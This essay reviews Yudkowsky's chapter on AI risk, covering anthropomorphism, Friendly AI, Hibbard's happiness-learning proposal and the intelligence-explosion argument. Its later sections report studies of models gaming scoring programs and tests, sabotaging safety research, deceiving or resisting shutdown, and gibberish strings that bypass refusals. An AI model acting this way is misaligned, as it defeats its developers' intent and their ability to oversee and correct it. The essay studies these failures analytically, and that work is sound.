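Yudkowsky writes that the "enormous space of possibilities" rules out anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning. That is too strong, because the size of the space shows only that an AI could be very unlike a person. It doesn't show how likely this is, since engineers don't choose designs at random. Nearly all of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters are gibberish, but readers rightly expect a book to contain sentences because a writer chose the letters.

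To judge how human an AI is likely to be, one needs to know how its makers produce it. Yudkowsky could not know this in 2008, but he suggested that researchers might accumulate algorithms that happened to work, without deeply understanding how the whole system operated, and trust that the result would be friendly. He made a good guess about this lack of understanding. The developers of today's language models don't write the rules that produce a model's behaviour, but train the model until its answers improve. *Persona vectors*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

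Yudkowsky did not foresee that the most capable machines would begin by learning to imitate enormous amounts of human writing. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the space of minds in much the same way as Yudkowsky. In *The space of minds*, he wrote that animals occupy only a single point or a little cloud in a large space. Evolution gave animals strong drives to survive, reproduce and gain status. Language models are shaped by different pressures, since they first learn to imitate text, and then developers reward them for completing tasks and select versions that users like. Karpathy therefore thinks it is a mistake to imagine a language model as an animal, but he adds that its roots in human writing make the case "muddled and confusing".

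### What machines learn from human writing

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), go further in *The Persona Selection Model* and defend anthropomorphism as a method. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict how all kinds of documents continue. To continue a story about two rival colleagues, for example, it needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. Developers then train the network further on conversations between a user and an assistant, which on this view mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the character.

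The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer is a result by Betley and colleagues. Training a model to put security flaws into computer code without telling the user also made it express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Nothing about code explains this, but a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for flawed code, the wider change disappeared, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is applauded for playing a bully in the school play and learns to act, not to bully. Reasoning about people gives the right answer in this case, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that such reasoning is never legitimate. However, Marks and colleagues were explaining results that other researchers had already found, and a correct prediction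 made in advance would be stronger evidence.

Models also pick up human habits that nobody intended to give them. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

Other mistakes look much less human. Marks and colleagues mention models that were good at advanced mathematics but said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one that told a user 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then said a line later that it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues say that in these cases the network is still trying to portray a human-like character but doing it badly, like an author who writes that water boils at 50°C because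 he believes it. This is plausible for arithmetic. But if a poor portrayal can explain any inhuman behaviour, such behaviour can hardly count against the theory. Whatever their cause, these failures matter to anyone trying to predict what a model will do, and human intuition is little help in anticipating them.

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that fits their theory less well. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. One was a probability puzzle of a kind the model tends to choose in tests, and the other was a request for help with mass poisoning. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. A faithful imitation of a user with a fair coin should give heads and tails about equally often. The model gave the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result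 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across many versions of the test, but before the further training, the network usually gave about even odds. So the Assistant's preferences had affected words that were supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the network has goals apart from the character it plays.

### The reply from Yudkowsky's side

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book with language models in view, and they still expect alien motives. The website Prometheus Root quotes their prediction that AIs will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and pursue them until humanity is extinct. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the interviewer asked Soares why people shouldn't take hope from the fact that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed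 on their genes, yet people invented contraception and founded monasteries. Similarly, a machine that behaves well in training may have acquired some other drive that happened to produce good behaviour there, and that drive may lead it to behave quite differently once it has more power or meets new situations.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in November 2025, shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. He points out that evolution could not have given early humans the direct aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns early what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so training can base its motives on those concepts. He also observes that when current models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, it has mostly been for reasons a person can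 follow, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange long-term goal.

Carlsmith grants Yudkowsky and Soares a good deal, including that a machine can understand honesty and not care about it. He finds some published records of models' reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that people would find the motives of current systems very strange if they really understood them. He mainly disagrees about how much that would matter. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use, and he hopes that an AI with odd motives might likewise reject any chance to seize power. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with machines smarter than people.

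Human motives would not necessarily be safe either. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and they worry about what models learn from fiction. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it finished with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the training text made the finished model behave worse. Yudkowsky had complained in 2008 that journalists treated the *Terminator* films as evidence about AI. The films are still not evidence about every possible mind, but language models now learn what an AI is like partly from them.

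The resemblance to people may not last. Networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by trial and error alone, with no human games to copy and so no human character to imitate. Developers now also train language models extensively by trial and error after the imitation stage. Marks and colleagues expect that much more of this training could produce goals that belong to no character in the training text. They had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but they describe this as an intuitive impression, not a measurement.

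## Friendly AI and the two ways of failing to build it

If people can't count on a machine to turn out like them, its makers have to give it good motives deliberately. In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković, Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" for both the knowledge this would take and the result, "an AI created with specified motivations". He means good motives, since he introduces the term by saying it would be nice to know how to build a nice AI, though the definition read literally would also cover a machine built to hurt people. In 2001 he had defined Friendly AI by its actions, which had to benefit people and not harm them. The change to motives matters because a weak machine with bad motives may behave as well as one with good motives.

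### Could a Friendly AI rewrite itself?

Yudkowsky often heard that Friendly AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own program and remove any constraints people had placed on it. He replies that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. An AI has to judge a proposed change by the motives it has at the time. Yudkowsky says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people don't die. He might be delighted with the pill afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take it now.

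On this view, a machine with good motives has no more reason to remove them than a kind person has to become cruel. But a rule that stops the machine from getting something it wants gives it a reason to look for a way round the rule. Yudkowsky therefore advises programmers to assume that an AI can read and rewrite all its own code. If it ever intends to stop being Friendly, its makers have already failed, even if a lock on the code prevents it from acting. He also warns against relying on a button that rewards the AI, since a cleverer machine might seize the button.

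The argument assumes that an AI's motives don't conflict. A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes is using one motive to remove another, and a machine with conflicting motives might do the same. The argument applies equally to bad motives. An AI that wanted something harmful would have as much reason to refuse a correction as Yudkowsky has to refuse the pill, so its makers would need to get its motives right before it was powerful enough to resist correction.

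Yudkowsky also objects to the word "impossible", because it makes a claim about every conceivable design, which a single success would refute. He points out that human beings are minds too, and that some of them are nice and wish they were nicer. But he thinks it more likely that the problem has a solution that nobody will get around to finding in time.

### Keeping goals stable by proof

A machine might still lose its good motives by accident while improving itself. Suppose each change to its program independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving its motives intact. The chance that they are still intact is about 37% after 1,000 changes and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

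Yudkowsky hoped that formal proof could give the reliability this requires. Every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules that a program can check, so a proof of ten billion steps is as trustworthy as a proof of ten. Chip engineers at the time still had to choose the intermediate steps themselves. He suggested that a true AI might be able to invent a large improvement to itself and also prove each step with extreme reliability. He offered this as one way an AI might keep its goals, and left the details to others.

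In November 2026 an AI combined these two abilities in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This removes one obstacle that Yudkowsky described. An AI guided by a mathematician found an enormous formal proof, and people can trust the result without reading every line.

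Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly even though nobody has proved it, but nobody has an exact statement of what it means for a machine to be good for people. A proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given. Yudkowsky's idea avoids part of this difficulty, since proving that a new version has the same goals as the old one doesn't require a definition of goodness, only goals precise enough to compare. In a language model, however, whatever serves as a goal is spread across billions of numbers that training has adjusted. If the original goals were wrong, a successful proof would also guarantee that the new version kept them.

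Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whose work Yudkowsky criticises in the chapter, says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that ethical properties of AI systems are difficult to prove. He proposes the more modest aim of estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. For a machine that changed itself thousands of times, the probability of failure at each change would have to be tiny.

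### Philosophical failure

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two loose and overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the machine does not work as its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so they would not help anyone even if they succeeded.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism. Many early communists were honest, intelligent idealists who could not yet learn from what happened in Soviet Russia. They expected labourers to work shorter hours, earn more and be happier. Yudkowsky uses them to show that people who cause a catastrophe need not be evil or unusually stupid. He thinks an admirer of libertarianism, or of any other political system, could make the same mistake.

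Yudkowsky separates the communists' decision into a value judgement and a factual belief. They judged that it would be good for people to be happier and richer, and they believed, wrongly, that communism would make them so. An AI whose goal was to improve people's lives could learn from the evidence that communism was failing to do so and change its plan. An AI whose makers had mistakenly given it communism as its goal, rather than as a means to better lives, would carry on regardless.

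Yudkowsky makes the same point with an imaginary history in which Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, lived before Copernicus and somebody built an AI before the telescope. Even if its programmers believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, the AI could have learned otherwise, but they would have needed to understand how to reason from evidence. Similarly, people who want a program to play chess better than they do can't supply the moves, so they have to define winning and let the program search.

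This is sensible advice about goals, but it makes communism an odd example of philosophical failure. By Yudkowsky's account, the idealists wanted something good but were wrong about how to get it. In the 2006 draft, he wrote that he would call the error philosophical but blame it on a lack of technical knowledge, but he cut this remark from the printed chapter. A clearer example would be someone who chose a bad goal, such as pleasure alone, and got a world of contented drug users.

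It isn't always clear which things are ends, either. Many people value democracy partly for its results and partly because they think everyone should have a say. A machine that treated elections only as a means might abolish them once it found a more efficient way to get the same results.

### Hibbard's proposal and the army's tanks

Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a proposal by Hibbard (2001). In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's for fictional robots would not control a machine cleverer than people. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what those machines had learned into more complex ones, so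 that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them.

Yudkowsky quotes this plan at length but stops just before Hibbard adds health and wealth to the things a machine could learn to value. Hibbard also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because killing unhappy people would raise the average. But his machines would still have to learn from examples what happiness is, and Yudkowsky attacks that step.

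He does so with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Its researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set until it sorted them all correctly, then tested it on the 100 photographs they had kept back. It got every one right, which a network that was only guessing would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

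Holding back half the photographs for testing is a good way to detect a network that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't help when the same accidental pattern appears in both halves.

### Did the tank story happen?

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, since he could not find a first-hand report. It is almost certainly untrue in this form, and nobody cites a report of the original experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many versions that disagree on the details. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The network relies on clouds in one version, and on shadows or badly matched film in others. In the versions that the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks are in the sunny pictures rather than the cloudy ones.

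In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford worked on a real system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The researchers also removed differences in overall brightness from the pictures, so their system probably could not have made the mistake in the story.

The mistake may have begun with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky about a talk he had heard in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. The essay's hypothesis is that the talk was about Kanal's project, and that people who repeated Fredkin's suggestion gradually came to report it as fact. This is plausible, but it depends on one person's memory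 after half a century, and Fredkin does not name the speaker.

Real failures of this kind are usually less complete. The essay describes a 2011 study in which Torralba and Efros trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a serious loss that still left the program far from useless. In another study, an older kind of image classifier had learned to recognise horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. The essay argues that modern networks are less likely to rely on a single accidental feature such as brightness, because they learn from huge and varied collections.

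### A galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky asks whether a machine that had learned what a smile is from smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. While the machine was weak, nobody would find out, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was much more intelligent than people and could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. By then its makers probably couldn't change it.

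Yudkowsky's August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* explains the problem with lists of examples. The table below shows a simplified version, in which two different rules give the same answer for everything the machine saw in training.

| Example | Label in training | Rule 1: smiling people | Rule 2: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | yes | yes | yes |
| Frowning person | no | no | no |
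| Cat | no | no | no |
| Molecular smiley face | never seen | no | yes |

An enormous number of rules can fit the same set of examples. With four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 64 of these ways still fit every label. With a grid 256 pixels wide and 256 high, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that power. A learner therefore has to favour some rules over others from the start, and these may not be the ones its teacher had in mind.

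This calculation shows that correct answers on the examples are weak evidence about very different cases, and a machine that could rebuild the galaxy would meet many such cases. It doesn't show that learners usually choose badly. If they did, no network could recognise a new photograph of a cat.

### The exchange with Hibbard

Hibbard objected to the draft the day after Yudkowsky announced it. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the army's network, assumed a poor version of the idea and ignored his newer work. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made the second complaint more sharply, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could hardly be too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

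Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, said that the problem affected learning from labelled examples in general, so Hibbard could not answer it by promising a different algorithm unless he showed that the new one avoided it. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors had asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was attacking, and most of those views had appeared only in conversation or on mailing lists. He described Hibbard's article as coming from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but it was a column in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard had begun it by explaining that it was about machine intelligence rather than visualisation.

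In a second reply, which Hibbard quoted at length on 15 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, since even a simple program can detect that two pictures are different. But he doubted that the machine would put them into the categories Hibbard wanted. Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human being, and that a machine would learn to sort things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

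Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not hold for his 2001 design. In that design, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then build the result, unchanged, into a much more intelligent machine. That second machine could plan brilliantly even though the part that rewarded it stayed crude.

By 2006, however, Hibbard had rejected this fixed recogniser. In a design he published in 2004, one process keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, while another learns actions that make them happy. This avoids the smiley-face problem as long as people can still correct the machine. Yudkowsky objected that the problem would return in another form, since a powerful machine could fake people's agreement by making tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

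As a fairer test, Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to criticise a machine that recognised emotions as well as any person, kept learning as people changed, treated death as the worst possible outcome and understood what gave each person long-term happiness. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs. In *Magical Categories*, he argues that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. This is a good reply to a plan for maximising smiles, but Hibbard was by then asking about long-term happiness, which the machine in Yudkowsky's example would not produce.

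A footnote in the printed chapter refers readers to both men's replies and describes the 2004 design. The online draft's footnote also reported Hibbard's statement that this design had replaced the 2001 one, but the printed footnote leaves that out.

### Do What I Mean

Yudkowsky argues that programmers cannot rely on a superintelligence to correct its code to match what they meant. They do not hand it the code to inspect and send back if there is a mistake, because "the code is the AI". Programmers would like an instruction they call Do-What-I-Mean, or DWIM. Yudkowsky thinks people might be able to build something like it with enough effort, but a mistake in it could be as dangerous as any other. If they defined it as making the programmer as satisfied as possible with the code, a superintelligence might do this by rewriting the programmer's brain.

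Hibbard later found almost the same flaw in his own work. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this was an example of a general problem that two other AI researchers, Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, had described. He called the smiley-face argument moot and never accepted Yudkowsky's example.

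His 2014 book, whose title page lists MIRI among his affiliations, offers a remedy in which the machine would judge the outcome at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, if it was considering drugging everybody into contentment next year, it could judge the result by the values people have today, before it can change them.

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argues that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute, agrees but says that learning what people value would not give the machine a motive to act on it. Hibbard tries to supply that motive by designing the machine to pursue human values, but his argument about intelligence doesn't show that such designs would succeed.

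The dispute continues. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the smiley-face story and reports the objection from Hibbard and others that a machine which reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly seem intelligent.

### What language models do

Language models make it possible to test part of this disagreement. They usually understand a vague request, but even then they have not always done what the user wants.

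Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked it to write a fast program for a calculation, it found the answer the scoring program had already worked out and returned that. o3 did this even though it could tell what people meant. When the researchers asked it ten times whether this sort of cheating was in line with what the user intended, it said no every time.

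Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built a stricter test, *ImpossibleBench*, in October 2025. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or interfering with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version.

In these studies the models cheated while researchers were watching. Yudkowsky had predicted something harder to detect, a machine that behaves well during development and badly once its situation changes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the machine keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated it in 2022 with a simple video game. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often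 ran skilfully past it to the end.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, describes an experiment at Anthropic that comes closer to Yudkowsky's prediction. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by trial and error on tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers gave it work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations with a user, the model behaved well in conversation, so a developer who tested it only that way would have thought it safe. It still misbehaved on longer tasks in which it acted on its own.

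This is the pattern Yudkowsky described, although it took only a change of task and no leap in intelligence. The experiment doesn't show how often the problem would arise by itself, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and chosen tasks where those tricks worked. More varied safety training reduced the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model went on cheating.

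That last result has no counterpart in the tank story, because a network that recognises clouds does not represent what its trainers would think of it. The language model behaved differently depending on whether it had reason to regard its cheating as wrong, much like the child in Marks and colleagues' comparison, who learns either to act or to bully. None of these experiments has tested the most frightening part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that a machine more capable than its makers would successfully resist correction.

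### A machine that works as its owners intended

Hibbard's machine that alters people to satisfy them fits both of Yudkowsky's kinds of failure, which he says can overlap. It does not behave as its designer expected, and its goal is a poor one, since most people want more from life than a feeling of satisfaction.

Hibbard's dialogue with Muehlhauser describes a case that fits neither kind of failure. Hibbard worries less about a machine that exterminates everyone because it can't learn human values than about one that serves "its wealthy and powerful human masters". It would know exactly what they valued and would dominate the rest of humanity for their benefit. This is not a technical failure, because the machine does what its makers expect. It is also hard to call it a philosophical failure, since they are not mistaken about what they want and are happy with the result.

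Yudkowsky could reply that he was classifying failed attempts at Friendly AI, and that these owners never attempted it. That is a fair defence of his classification, but it means solving both of his problems would not be enough to make powerful AI safe for everyone. Solving them could even help these owners, who would also need a machine that reliably kept the goals they gave it. Hibbard thought this political problem was harder than the technical one. Muehlhauser shared the worry but wasn't sure which was harder.

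## Why the chapter expected a sudden jump in machine intelligence

In his chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Yudkowsky writes that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast", and he considers this one of the most important facts about AI for anyone worried about human survival. If a machine with faulty motives became more capable only gradually, its makers might have years to notice and correct the fault, but Yudkowsky does not count on their having that long.

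### The argument for an intelligence explosion

His main reason is recursive self-improvement. An AI that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at designing AI, so it can improve its own design, which makes it better still at finding the next improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more formal version in 2010. Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs these:

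1. Greater intelligence makes a mind better at designing AI.
2. An AI can change its own design, because its design is a program.
3. Somebody will build an AI able to make useful changes of this kind.
4. The AI, or whoever runs it, will choose to make them.
5. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar value.
6. Each round of improvement takes little time by human standards.
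7. Nothing stops the process until the AI is far more intelligent than people.
8. Therefore the AI's intelligence could rise from below the human level to far above it in a short time.

Yudkowsky explains the second premise by contrasting evolution and human learning with AI, which could rewrite the machinery that does the improving. Natural selection has improved organisms for billions of years, but it still works by random mutation and survival. Sexual reproduction made it faster without giving it foresight. People have built up a great deal of knowledge, but their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, and neither language nor science made their neurons fire faster.

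On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky says that an AI that can improve itself won't necessarily do so, and he suggests that a Friendly AI might choose to grow slowly enough for people to manage. At present, the motive for AI to improve AI comes from companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

Yudkowsky supports the seventh premise with physics. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and he calculates that a machine could think a million times faster than a brain. This shows that much faster minds are physically possible, but not that a faster mind would keep finding better designs. The argument depends mostly on the fifth and sixth premises, which he supports mainly with an analogy.

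### Fermi's reactor

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The pile's behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that caused another fission. The team added material layer by layer, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

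On 2 December 1942 the physicists withdrew the last control rod in stages. The rod was a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. At each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that he let the pile run, increasing about 16,000 times in total.

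Yudkowsky asks what would happen if self-improvements multiplied in the same way. If one improvement triggers k others on average, and each of those triggers k more, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in total, including the first, before the process dies out. When k is 1.0006, the total grows without limit, and the number of new improvements in each generation doubles about every 1,156 generations.

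A tiny difference in k determines whether the process fades or explodes. The physicists crossed that threshold without suddenly adding a lot more uranium, and Yudkowsky infers that steady work on AI could also have a sudden result. He adds that the slow pace of AI research is not a good guide to how fast a finished AI would change. Physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it was running, events inside it happened at the speed of nuclear reactions.

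### If the multiplier falls

Fermi's pile used hardly any of its uranium in 28 minutes, so its fuel did not get scarcer as the reaction grew. But designers usually find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder, which would make k fall. The table shows how much a fall in k matters.

| Behaviour of k | What follows from one improvement |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9994 | About 1,667 improvements in all, and then no more |
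| Stays at 1.0006 | No limit; new improvements double every 1,156 generations |
| Starts at 1.0006 and falls by 0.000001 each generation | New improvements per generation rise by about 20% over 600 generations, then die away |
| Starts at 2 and falls by 10% each generation | New improvements per generation peak at 14 in the seventh generation; about 107 in all |

In the third row, a decline too small for anyone to notice turns endless, explosive growth into a small burst of improvement that dies out. The last row is more worrying, because a hundred improvements in quick succession might take a machine well past human ability before the process ended.

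The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives an even simpler case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where each gain is half as large as the one before. A machine that started with an ability of 100 and first gained 50 would reach 150, then 175, then 187.5. It could keep improving itself for ever without reaching 200.

Counting improvements also leaves out how large each one is. A process that dies out could still make a machine much more capable. If each of the 1,667 improvements in the first row made the machine 0.1% more capable, together they would make it about five times as capable.

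The value of k also does not determine how long a generation lasts. At one generation a day, 1,156 generations would take more than three years. If each generation required a new model that took six months to develop, the same number would take 578 years. In Fermi's pile, most neutrons appeared within a ten-thousandth of a second, but the rest, fewer than 1%, took about ten seconds on average, which was enough to slow the whole reaction. Yudkowsky calculates that without this delay the same k would have doubled the radiation every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Nobody in 2008 could measure the equivalent delay in a self-improving AI the way physicists could measure it in uranium, so the analogy could not show whether an intelligence explosion would take hours or decades.

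Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gives the idea a more exact form in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). His counterpart to k is

R = χa/σ

where a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and development, and σ is how quickly further research gets harder. If a is 3, half the gain survives and σ is 1, then R is 1.5 and improvements build on one another. If research gets harder twice as quickly, R falls to 0.75 and their effects fade.

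Burtsev also finds that a runaway phase can end on its own as σ rises, unless a new scientific advance creates more room for improvement. The time needed to develop each new system also limits how fast ability can grow. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain in ability from each improvement would take at least about ten months to double, however many researchers or computers a company added. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

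### Apes, venture capital and Einstein

Yudkowsky also expects a jump for reasons that would apply even if human programmers did all the improving. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection acted fairly steadily on our ancestors for millions of years, and their brains grew gradually, yet at some point they "went from caves to skyscrapers in the blink of an evolutionary eye". Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex. He concludes that small increases in hardware can support large improvements in software, and that the software matters more.

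The example of human progress from caves to skyscrapers is weaker than it looks. By Yudkowsky's own account, human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, and nobody built a skyscraper until the nineteenth century. Most of the progress therefore came from knowledge that people passed on and added to, not from further improvements in the brain. He could plausibly reply that a threshold in the brain made this accumulation possible, but in that case the jump took tens of thousands of years to show its full effect. An AI might need far less time, since it could start with everything people have already written down.

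Yudkowsky imagines a promising prototype that attracts $100 million in venture capital, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. He doubts that this would make the AI a thousand times as intelligent, but adds that nobody could calculate the effect. He later mentions an AI that seizes much of the internet's computing power for itself. A sudden increase in computing power could cause one jump in intelligence without any self-improvement, though a second jump would require more hardware.

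Yudkowsky's last reason is that some jumps might be illusions. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, but people imagine them at opposite ends. An AI could slowly pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone still called it stupid, then cross the small gap between the least and most intelligent humans in about a month. He doesn't think this exact scenario is likely, mainly because he expects self-improvement to make progress less steady.

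Language models have taken longer, with more than three years passing between the success of ChatGPT and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. They also did not move along a single scale, since some of the models that Marks and colleagues describe could do advanced mathematics but still got simple arithmetic wrong. Still, three or four years is a very short time for a technology to go from holding a conversation to solving a problem that had been open since 1859, and many people who expected the gap to be wide were surprised.

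### Insight against hardware

Yudkowsky calls the idea that large computers are what makes AI possible "an extremely questionable assumption." He suspects that futurists talk about hardware because its progress is easy to graph, unlike progress in understanding intelligence. In his view, AI doesn't require a fixed amount of computing power. The better the hardware, the less AI's builders need to understand intelligence. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error.

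Faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, or by combining techniques that work for reasons nobody knows. Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why they would make it easier to build a Friendly one. He can accept people failing at both tasks or succeeding at both, but not succeeding at AI while failing at Friendliness, which each new generation of chips makes easier.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, has borne out this warning. Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky likens some researchers to alchemists because they once expected intelligence from neural networks trained by backpropagation but had no account of why the method should produce it. Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a network contributed to a mistake, so that a program can adjust the connection. Developers now train language models this way, and with enough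 data and computing power the method has worked, even though they still can't explain most of what goes on inside the models.

He was much less right about what had been holding the field back. Hardware has been an enabling factor, although insight has mattered too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR treats a new model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the quality of its developers' methods. Anthropic has called better methods "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as extra computing power. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its research and says it may become a more important one. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models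 that reason at length before answering.

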